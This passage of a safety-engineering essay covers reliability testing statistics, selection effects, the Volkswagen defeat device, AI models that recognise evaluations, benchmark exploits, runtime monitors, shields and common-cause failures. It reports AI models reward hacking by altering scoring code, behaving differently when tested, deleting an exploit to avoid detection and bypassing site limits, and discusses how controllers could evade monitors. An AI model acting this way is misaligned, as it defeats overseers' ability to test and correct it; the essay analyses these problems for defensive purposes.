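Suppose a product fails on each demand with probability p. It gets through N demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the same expression as for a search that tries n candidates and finds no exploit, with test demands in place of candidates. A tester who wants confidence C that the failure probability is below p must choose N so that a product as bad as p would pass at most 1 − C of the time:

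(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

N ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For 99% confidence in a failure probability below one in 10,000, N is about 46,050.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
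| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The 99% confidence level is a property of the test, and it means that a product right at the limit would pass only one time in a hundred. The probability that a particular product is good also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

The rule relies on several assumptions:

- The demands come from the operational profile, in the same proportions as in real use.
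- Each demand is independent of the others, and the failure probability stays constant.
- The tester notices every failure.
- Nobody chose the product because it did well on these demands.
- The product does not behave differently when someone is testing it.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out the first three for conventional software and insist that all three hold rigorously. They do not list the last two, which rarely cause trouble with a passive system.

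### Limits that hold for passive systems

Even when every assumption holds, testing would take too long to show that a system meets the most demanding reliability targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for over 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still take 114 years to produce one.

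Butler and Finelli also checked whether reliability growth models, which extend the trend in a program's failure rate after each fix, offer a shortcut. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

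Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. For someone who starts with no opinion about the software, the probability that it survives another s hours after t hours without failure is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million. Anyone who expects better must have had a strong reason to do so before the test began.

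People usually cite a good development process as a reason to expect a dependable product. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a process's past success justifies. If a method has produced a sufficiently dependable product in each of n projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves one chance in twelve that the next product falls short. Companies rarely have ten comparable projects with measured dependability.

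Some engineers reject such statistics for most software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter passes 65,535. It would pass the 46,050-demand test but is certain to fail later. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure before it failed. The aviation standard DO-178C likewise does not assign a failure rate to software, whereas an annex to IEC 61508 lists about 46,000 failure-free demands as the history required for SIL 3 at 99% confidence.

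Both programs break assumptions that Ladkin and Littlewood state openly, so they don't refute the rule, but they do show how hard it is to know that the assumptions hold. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which developers assured assessors that they had deliberately avoided making their software depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

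### Demands that differ from real use

Small differences between test demands and real ones can make an estimated failure rate badly wrong. Some critical software has a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The supplier's operating records would normally not include that combination. If it occurs once in 1,000 demands at a customer's plant, the software fails at least ten times as often as one would estimate from 46,050 clean demands.

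This happens to a passive system only through bad luck, but a system that chooses its own inputs can cause it regularly. The car in the earlier example learned to spend 12% of its time behind trailers that its sensor misjudged, while human drivers spend 0.5% of their time there. Suppose testers draw 46,050 demands from records of human driving, and the car fails only behind those trailers. A test with no failures then supports a failure probability below 2% behind such a trailer. In the car's own driving, that allows an overall failure probability of up to 0.24%, or about one in 400. The testers could avoid this mistake by recording where the finished car drives and drawing their demands from those records.

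Independence is also easy to lose when a computer generates the demands. If testers write 50 driving scenarios and make 921 variations of each, they have 46,050 demands, but only 50 independent ones if the variations make no difference to whether the car fails. Fifty results without a failure support a claim that the failure probability is below about 9%, at the same 99% confidence.

### Choosing a product by its test results

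Suppose a team trains 300 controllers, each of which fails once in 10,000 demands and is therefore unsafe by the chosen standard. Each has a 1% chance of getting through its own random set of 46,050 demands. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The team will probably end up with an unsafe controller and a test record that, read alone, appears to justify 99% confidence.

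An assessor can guard against this kind of luck fairly cheaply. If the team tries k candidates, dividing the permitted 1% among them gives

N ≥ ln((1 − C)/k) / ln(1 − p).

For 300 candidates, N rises from 46,050 to about 103,000, and for a million candidates only to about 184,000. The developer has to tell the assessor how many candidates there were. Designs that pass by luck are mostly those that are nearly good enough. A controller that fails once in 1,000 demands would complete 46,050 demands without a failure only about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

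Very unsafe designs that pass a test usually pass because the test never triggers their flaw. Suppose testers always run the surveillance camera in a floodlit yard, and some controllers sweep properly under floodlights but follow people in the dark. Those controllers will pass any number of floodlit tests. If following people also raises their score, a team that chooses the highest scorer among the controllers that passed will choose one of them.

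How strongly a pass indicates safety also depends on the proportion of candidates that are safe before testing. The next table assumes that safe candidates always pass and unsafe ones pass 1% of the time.

| Share of candidates that are safe | Chance that a candidate that passed is safe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Training new candidates until one passes doesn't change these odds, but it ensures that something eventually passes. If a team trained only one controller under the conditions in the bottom row, the controller would almost certainly fail and the team would have nothing to ship.

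### How carmakers met emissions tests

Car emissions testing is an example of people optimizing against a test for many years. Until 2017, laboratories in the European Union tested new cars on rollers, following a 20-minute schedule of speeds that every manufacturer knew to the second. Manufacturers could legally charge the battery fully beforehand and declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the one measured. Engines that switch off at a standstill did well because the car stood still for about a quarter of the schedule.

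The *From Laboratory to Road* reports, published by the research group the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared official fuel consumption figures with drivers' own records. Cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 40% more by 2015. Driving habits are unlikely to have changed that much, so most of the increase in the gap probably came from manufacturers fitting cars and test preparations to the test schedule, which they could do without the car recognising that it was being tested.

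Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. It used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to work out whether the car was on rollers. If so, the car cleaned its exhaust properly. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such software a defeat device. The cars had passed the official tests for years, and would have passed thousands more of the same kind.

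In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although it had met the limit in a laboratory test on rollers. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars contained software that could recognize such tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, so the case is weak evidence about what a search would produce. But it shows that if a product can recognize its tests, passing them is not evidence of how it behaves in use, however many it passes.

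The software update that Volkswagen issued as a repair cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. That covers the laboratory's range of 20 to 30 degrees but excludes much of a European winter. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this temperature limit was also a defeat device.

Since 2017, new models in the EU have also had to pass a test of nitrogen oxide and particle emissions on public roads, using portable equipment. The route varies, so manufacturers can't tune a car to a fixed schedule, and a car gains little from recognising the test because it consists of ordinary driving. Regulators kept the laboratory test for carbon dioxide but made its schedule longer and more realistic. According to the ICCT, the gap between laboratory and road carbon dioxide emissions was about 8% in 2018, soon after the change, and had grown to about 14% by 2022.

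### AI models that recognise evaluations

Suppose an AI model recognises a fraction r of the test demands as tests and behaves well on all of those. Its failure rate in the test is then 1 − r times its rate in real use, so the tester needs N/(1 − r) demands without a failure instead of N, but seldom knows r. If the model recognises 90% of the demands, 46,050 becomes 460,500, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough.

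In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model's recognition that it is being tested affects the evidence only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reports such a change. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. The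 improvement may therefore be smaller in real use than in the tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, describes a research task on which o3 tried to cheat in every run. METR suggests that a model may treat such tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week project that repeated the work on a task about optimizing model training, where a second model acting as judge found cheating in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not reduce the cheating, but o3 showed signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. When the instructions described the situation more fully, cheating fell to three runs in ten. The new instructions may have changed more than o3's awareness of being evaluated,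 but behaviour that depends this much on the setting is hard to predict from a test.

A model may also interfere with the evidence. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, which documents the model deleting an exploit after running it, to avoid detection. A tester who relied on the files left behind would have recorded a clean result.

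### Attacks on scoring

Looking back after nearly twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining question was whether testers could trust the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. If that program misses one failure in five at random, testers can compensate by running 25% more demands. But when a system searches for loopholes, the misses are no longer random, because the search favours failures that the program doesn't detect.

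When METR tested o3 before its release, the model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR thinks this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks were also harder and ran in different software. The model mostly cheated by altering the scoring code or finding an answer that the scorer had stored. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried this. METR knows of only one case of a person cheating this way on its tasks, although it paid people for high scores.

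METR's detection was incomplete. It compared two methods on one set of runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking suspiciously high scores turned up three cases of cheating, and having another model read the transcripts turned up four. Only two cases were found by both methods, so the score check missed two and the transcript review missed one. METR warns that its cheating rates may be considerable underestimates.

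A team at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked the scoring of eight well-known AI benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's program scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

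The following month, Wang and colleagues at Berkeley published a larger study of ten benchmarks. They had an AI coding agent examine how each benchmark worked, look for weaknesses and write an exploit. The exploits could use only the official way of starting the benchmark and the information and actions available to a model during the test. They scored close to 100% on nine benchmarks, including OSWorld, and the audit found 219 flaws. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task. The most damaging usually arose because the agent being tested worked in the same environment as the checker, or because the checker relied on results that the agent could alter.

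These scores show what a search could reach and don't imply that published results came from cheating. However, the 81.4% that one model's developers reported on the coding benchmark SWE-bench did come partly from cheating. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the human-written fixes in the projects' stored history.

Repairing the benchmarks had mixed success. One round of patches blocked almost all the original exploits, but when Wang and colleagues let their agent attack again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Further rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks on those four below 10%, and to zero on two of them. These four already kept the agent well separated from the checker. The other six had a flaw in their basic design that patches could not remove.

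Tests can also be wrong without an attacker. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines a checked subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI selected the 138 of its 500 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flaws were tests that could reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in another 18.8% they required features not mentioned in the problem. Wang and colleagues instead describe the flaws as tests that wrong solutions could pass. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 found hard, the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362.

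OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of the problems or their solutions from memory. One of these models, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In cases like these, the benchmark partly measures what a model saw in training, and the demands no longer represent new work.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The paper estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault reviewers cited most often was incomplete tests, which an unfinished repair can pass. The best models score 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks are sound by this estimate, so the models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

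In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used such a score as a reward to train a small language model on tasks that included repairing software and reporting the results. In one task, the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the amount of real repair work fell. Shen could see the difference only because a separate check, which the model could not alter, measured the work itself.

Training also produced rule-breaking on tasks where Shen had observed none before. A clean record therefore doesn't carry over to a model that has had more training, and Daniels and Tudor make the same point about any new software version. The earlier record was also quite weak evidence, because Shen typically made 48 attempts at a task, and 48 clean attempts show with 99% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 9%.

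### Sealed, fresh and randomized tests

In a sealed test plan, people outside the development team write the demands and keep them secret. AMLAS-RL, a method for assuring systems trained by trial and error, also calls for a separate verification team. Sealing works best if the developers learn only whether a candidate passed. Because they then learn nothing from a failure except that they need to try again, they can test up to 300 candidates in turn on the same 103,000 secret demands, stop at the first to pass, and keep the 99% confidence.

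Engineers want to know which demands a product failed on so that they can correct the fault. Once they know, the demands are no longer secret, and the engineers can fit the next version to them. The demands also have to stay out of the training data, which is why OpenAI now favours privately written tests.

Fresh tests for each candidate solve the problem of disclosure, because testers can explain every failure in full if they won't use those demands again. But the more candidates are tested, the more likely it is that one passes by luck, so the assessor still has to count them. Fresh tests also won't reveal that a controller misbehaves in the dark if every demand comes from the same floodlit yard.

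A system can still detect a test that is secret or new. A Volkswagen's software would have detected a test on rollers as easily with a secret speed schedule as with a published one, because the steering wheel wasn't moving. Randomized field tests address this by making the test part of real use. For example, the yard camera's owner could record the whole yard with a second camera and, after the nights are over, pick some at random to check. The controller can't detect which nights will be checked because the owner hasn't picked them yet.

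| Repair | Search on the objective | Search on the tests | A system that recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test plan | Reveals a gamed objective if the demands exercise it | Withstands it while the demands stay secret | Fails if the tests look like tests |
| Fresh tests for each candidate | Reveals a gamed objective if the demands exercise it | Withstands tuning to particular demands, but not a shared blind spot | Fails if the tests look like tests |
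| Randomized field tests | Reveals a gamed objective as often as real use does | Withstands it if each version gets new checks | Withstands it if the system can't tell which occasions count |

None of these repairs prevents a search from exploiting the objective, and all of them depend on a measurement the system can't influence. For example, if the owner judged the random nights by the controller's own count of detections, the camera that follows people would look excellent.

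Field tests are also slow, and they reveal a failure only after it has affected someone. That may be acceptable for a surveillance camera, but not for a reactor. The owner would need 459 nights without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that the camera fails to monitor the yard on fewer than one night in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one night in 10,000 would take a fleet of 100 cameras about fifteen months, and a software update during that time would normally mean restarting the test.

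## Independent safety functions, redundancy and margins

Testing can rarely show that an optimizer is safe enough, so engineers often don't rely on it for safety. They let it run the equipment and add a simple, separate system that stops the equipment when conditions become dangerous. A reactor trip, for example, shuts down the reactor at high pressure, whether a pump has jammed or a trained controller has learned that high pressure earns more reward. This is probably conventional safety engineering's strongest defense against specification gaming, because nobody has to predict what the search will find.

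### Equipment, controller and safety function

IEC 61508 separates the equipment, such as a reactor, from the control system that runs it and from the safety functions that protect people from both. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, explains that analysts first consider the risk without safety functions, then work out how much the safety functions must reduce it.

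The standard also bars a company from claiming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), unless the company develops that system to the standard's requirements too. But a trained controller may trigger the trip often even when it is working properly, as the surveillance camera would with its alarm, so the company also needs evidence of how often that happens.

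A dependable safety function can also be the wrong one. Fowler divides its effect into parts:

actual risk reduction = greatest possible reduction − reduction lost when it fails to act − new risk when it acts wrongly.

Suppose a group of reactors would have 100 dangerous events over their lifetime, and a flawless pressure trip would prevent 95 of them. In the other five, the vessel overheats at normal pressure. A trip that fails once in 200 demands prevents about 94.5 events, so making it more dependable would prevent at most half an event more. Now suppose the controller is trained with a reward for production, which every trip interrupts. It may learn to raise output by running the vessel hotter while keeping the pressure normal, and overheating that the pressure trip cannot prevent could become routine.

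*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) makes the best case for this approach, arguing that engineers should often aim to use AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. If an independent safety function protects the equipment, a badly behaved AI mostly causes needless shutdowns, which are a reliability problem. The paper also proposes keeping the old control software and having a monitor return control to it when the AI performs badly. In a car, simple rules applied to radar or laser measurements could prevent collisions while AI handles smoother driving.

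They think the AI could even go on learning in operation, because the arrangement treats it as a black box. This is riskier than they suggest. If the AI loses reward whenever the old software takes over, it gains from anything that prevents a takeover, including keeping the monitor's readings normal when the process is abnormal. A safety function with its own sensors would still protect the equipment, but one that shared the monitor's sensors might not.

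### Run-time assurance and shielding

An aircraft can't be switched off in flight, so its safety layer has to be able to fly it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes an arrangement for drones called run-time assurance. The untrusted part, called the complex function, can be a neural network or any other software not developed to aviation standards. Developers have to assure the four parts around it. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor checks for signs of danger, a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and a switch gives control to either the complex function or the recovery function.

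The US Air Force's F-16s already carry a system of this kind, with the pilot as the untrusted component, to stop them flying into the ground. When a crash is imminent, the system takes over and performs a predefined roll and pull (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021), then returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its complex main controller runs alongside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that design.

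Run-time assurance protects an aircraft only in situations where the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can also deal with it. If D_M is the set of situations that the monitors cover and D_RF the set that the recovery functions cover, then the protected set is

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

For example, suppose a delivery drone flies towards a wall at 20 metres per second. The drone travels 10 metres in the half second that the monitor and switch take to react, and another 40 while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so the monitor has to trigger at least 50 metres from the wall. But if a heavy parcel reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 60 metres. A monitor set at 50 metres would then detect the danger too late to stop the drone from hitting the wall.

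A cautious human pilot who slows down early might never run into this error, but a controller rewarded for fast deliveries will fly as close to the limit as the monitor allows, so it could run into it with every heavy parcel. ASTM tells designers to determine the coverage and use the system only within it. When the controller is an optimizer, designers have to check the situations it will seek out as well as those common today.

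The monitor also has to be easier to assure than the function it watches. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that deciding when to switch can itself require judgement under uncertainty. If developers need AI to make that decision, assuring the monitor is at least as hard as assuring the original function. A monitor that measures the distance to a wall avoids this problem, while one that has to recognise pedestrians does not. (ISO/IEC also suggest supervision functions for AI systems.)

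Researchers in reinforcement learning call a similar safeguard a shield. It uses a model to predict where each proposed action could lead, and replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. If a cleaning robot is about to move towards a staircase and could slide over the edge, the shield makes it stop or turn.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) presents a related method in which the main controller must supply, at each step, a sequence of moves that leads back to a region where a backup controller can keep the system safe. The safety software stores this sequence. If the main controller fails to supply a new one, the software carries out the stored sequence and permanently hands control to the backup. The paper proves that the method keeps a deterministic system safe for all time, but the proof relies on an accurate model of how the system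 moves.

Developers also have to decide whether to use a shield during training. It can prevent accidents while the robot learns, and the robot learns to work within the shield's limits. But training then also rewards any action that gains from a mistake in the shield's model. If developers add the shield only after training, the robot has not been selected for getting around it, but it may keep proposing actions that the shield blocks. One compromise is to train with a shield and then add another safety layer that uses a different sensor and played no part in training.

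### Shared failures and search

Suppose two layers each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in a million demands. But a hard frost may block both pressure sensors, or one technician may calibrate both wrongly. Engineers often allow for this with a common-cause factor, β, the fraction of a layer's failures whose cause also disables the other. If p is each layer's failure probability, then

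P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β at 10%, shared causes disable both layers once in 10,000 demands, and independent failures that happen to coincide add less than one in a million. Even with β at 1%, the layers fail together about once in 91,000 demands. A third layer adds little protection if the shared causes disable it too.

Programs can share causes of failure even when different people write them. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. All the students worked from the same specification, for software that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random cases and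 compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

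The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California failed in every one of those cases. It would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. Other pairs had no failures in common. A buyer who knew only that different people wrote the programs could not have predicted how much their failures would overlap.

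Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate the benefit of using several versions by assuming that they fail independently. They did not conclude that using several versions never helps, and their experiment covered only one problem and fairly short programs. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that critical systems need. The question has become practical again because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Models trained on much the same code might share even more mistakes than the students did.

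Knight and Leveson's programs were tested on random inputs, not by a search for inputs that defeated several of them. Suppose instead that a controller scores higher for a harmful behaviour that gets past two safety layers, and that each layer misses one harmful behaviour in 1,000. If the layers are independent, one in a million gets past both, and a search through a million harmful behaviours has a 63% chance of finding one. With a 10% common-cause factor, about a tenth of the behaviours that get past one layer also get past the other, and a search through about 10,000 has the same chance.

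Independence makes the search about 100 times longer, which can help a lot if training is short. But if the search succeeds, training makes the controller repeat the behaviour, and both layers may then fail on almost every demand. The figures of one in a million and one in 10,000 don't apply to this controller, because they hold only for behaviours that training has not selected for getting past the layers.

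The search can be much shorter if the reward also reveals which layer stopped a behaviour. The controller might need about 1,000 attempts to find a way past one layer. It could then keep that trick and find a way past the other in about 1,000 more, for a total of about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. This works only if one behaviour can combine both tricks. Developers can make the search harder by keeping the results of at least one layer out of training.

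### Layers of alignment training

AI developers also combine methods in the hope that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows how much the benefit depends on the methods failing independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, but one in ten when they fail under exactly the same conditions.

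Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. One rewards a model according to people's judgements, another uses an AI's judgements, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. According to the assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
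- a model learns early in its development to pretend to be aligned
- narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- a model generalizes dangerously from its alignment training.

The two techniques that use AI supervisors also share a sixth weakness, which is that the systems might collude. Combining all three techniques would therefore add much less protection than three independent techniques would. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, where two AIs argue before a judge, with representation engineering, which reads or changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their table, dangerous generalization is the only condition under which both clearly fail, though the cost of debate is uncertain.

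The researchers call these judgements highly exploratory, and their table and text contradict each other on whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. The table can't be used to derive a probability of joint failure. The overlap among the three common techniques is still plausible, because all three depend on a supervisor recognising good behaviour and on similar training to instil it.

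Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that developers should surround AI agents with input filters, limits on tools, output screening, isolated environments, monitors and human approval. They write that each layer operates independently, which is plausible for an isolated environment with no network connection and a person who approves payments. It is less plausible for an input filter and an output filter built on the same language model, since a request in an unusual code might get past both. Their formal result on combining layers assumes independence, so developers who rely on it would have to show that the layers in their own system are independent.

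### When a separate layer holds

A steam turbine that suddenly loses its load can speed up until it flies apart. An overspeed trip prevents this by closing the steam valve, typically at about 110% of normal speed. Many older trips are purely mechanical. A spring holds a small bolt inside the spinning shaft, and at the trip speed the bolt flies outwards and strikes a lever. A trained controller can prevent the trip from acting only by keeping the turbine below that speed, which is what the owner wants.

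| What the layer needs | Overspeed trip | Filter on an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement that the optimizer can't change without changing the danger itself | Yes, the speed of the shaft | Usually not, because the agent writes the commands that the filter reads |
| Authority to act in time | Yes, the valve closes whatever the controller commands | Only over actions that pass through the filter |
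| A safe state | Yes, the turbine at rest | Sometimes, since refusing a payment is usually safe but stopping halfway through a database change may not be |

A filter might block every command that deletes a customer's file, for example. An agent that needs disk space could instead overwrite the file with an empty one, or move it to a folder that another program clears each night. Each command looks harmless, but the customer still loses the file. The filter's developer can block these routes too, but only after recognising them, which again means trying to list every loophole.

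Filters are still useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, among other things. When it detects one, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier therefore has the authority to intervene and, in a test environment, a fairly safe state to return to. But it has to recognise an attempt from what the model does, and a capable model may find an approach that it misses. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

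Developers can put some limits on agents that work more like the overspeed trip. If a bank caps an agent's account at $500 a day, the agent can't exceed the cap by describing a payment differently, because the bank counts the money itself and has the authority to refuse. When it refuses a payment, the money stays in the account. This works only if the agent has no other account and no way to change the cap. Such limits work best for harms that come in countable amounts, and they don't prevent a $20 payment to the wrong person.

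Physical systems can fail these conditions too. If the reactor's controller and its trip share a pressure sensor, the controller may learn to exploit the sensor's errors, as the car that followed trailers did, and the trip will receive the same false reading. A separate sensor with a different operating principle would help. A self-driving car on a fast road has no safe state like a turbine at rest, because stopping in traffic is also dangerous.

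### Margins that survive optimization

Engineers also leave margins by making things stronger, or stopping them earlier, than the calculations require. While trying to minimise the weight of thin shells, such as the walls of rocket tanks, structural engineers found that optimization can remove these margins. A thin cylinder pressed from both ends can suddenly crumple, or buckle. Real cylinders often buckled at a small fraction of the load that theory predicted for perfect ones, because they had slight dents and ripples.

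The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how sensitive they are. For an ordinary metal cylinder with one particularly harmful pattern of ripples, his theory gives

(1 − λ)² ≈ 2.48 λ δ/t,

where λ is the fraction of the perfect cylinder's strength that remains, δ the height of the ripples and t the thickness of the wall. Ripples a tenth as high as the wall is thick leave 61% of the strength, and ripples a fifth as high leave only 50%. If the wall is one millimetre thick, ripples of 0.2 millimetres are enough to halve its strength.

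Minimising weight can make a shell even more sensitive to small dents. A cylinder with stiffening ribs can buckle either in the skin between the ribs or as a whole. If the skin is stronger than it needs to be, an optimizer can save weight by thinning it until both kinds of buckling occur at the same calculated load. A small dent in a real cylinder can then make the skin buckle below that load, which weakens the whole cylinder and makes it buckle too. The calculation left out dents, so the optimizer removed the spare strength that had protected against them.

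One remedy is a knock-down factor, a number below one by which engineers multiply the calculated strength. They usually base it on tests of real shells. A NASA guideline from the 1960s gives a factor of about 0.36 for a cylinder whose radius is 400 times its wall thickness, so if theory predicts that such a cylinder can carry 100 tonnes, designers assume it can carry 36.

Reducing every design's calculated strength by the same factor leads to a stronger structure, but it doesn't show which designs are sensitive to imperfections. Suppose two designs weigh the same. Design A carries 100 tonnes if perfect and 40 with a likely dent, while design B carries 90 if perfect and 60 with the dent. The factor reduces the calculated strengths to 36 and 32 tonnes, so the optimizer still selects A. A factor based on tests of conventional shells may also overestimate the strength of a new, highly optimized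 shape.

In robust optimization, engineers instead include the dents in the calculation. They score each design by the load it carries with the worst dent up to a chosen size, so B scores higher, by 60 tonnes to 40. This works better because the search now favors designs that tolerate dents. The search can still exploit an imperfection that the engineers left out, such as a load that presses harder on one side.

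A margin in a separate safety layer is harder for the optimizer to remove. If engineers set the drone's monitor to trigger 70 metres from the wall instead of 50, a drone with a heavy parcel will stop with 10 metres to spare. The controller may fly up to the new limit on every delivery, but it can't move the limit. The engineers have to choose the distance for the heaviest parcel, strongest wind and highest speed that the controller can combine, even if those conditions have rarely occurred together.

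## Correcting faults as they are found

Some faults survive every earlier step, and safety engineers plan for this. Suppose the delivery drone with the heavy parcel hits the wall. The operator reports the accident, investigators trace it to the longer braking distance, and engineers move the monitor's trigger from 50 metres to 70. They then repeat the failed flight with parcels of several weights, and rerun the older tests in case the change broke something else. This process is repeated after each incident for as long as the drone is in service. Littlewood and Wright write in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that developers of such software commonly have to remove every fault they know of.

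Correction starts only when somebody notices a failure, and failures can be hard to notice. Anthropic searched its records for security incidents that its models had caused, but its first scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August 2026 while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

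### Why repair makes a product more reliable

The worst-case bound that Bishop applied to the SIL 1 project comes from a model of this loop. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, consider a fault that causes failures at a rate λ, and assume that engineers remove it the first time it does so. The fault survives t hours of use with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is

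λe^(−λt).

A frequent fault contributes little because engineers have almost certainly removed it by then, and a very rare one because its failure rate λ is small. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). After 1,000 hours, for example, no single fault is expected to add more than one failure in about 2,700 hours. With N faults, the total is at most N/(et). This bound keeps falling as people use the product, and engineers can calculate it without knowing how often each fault occurs.

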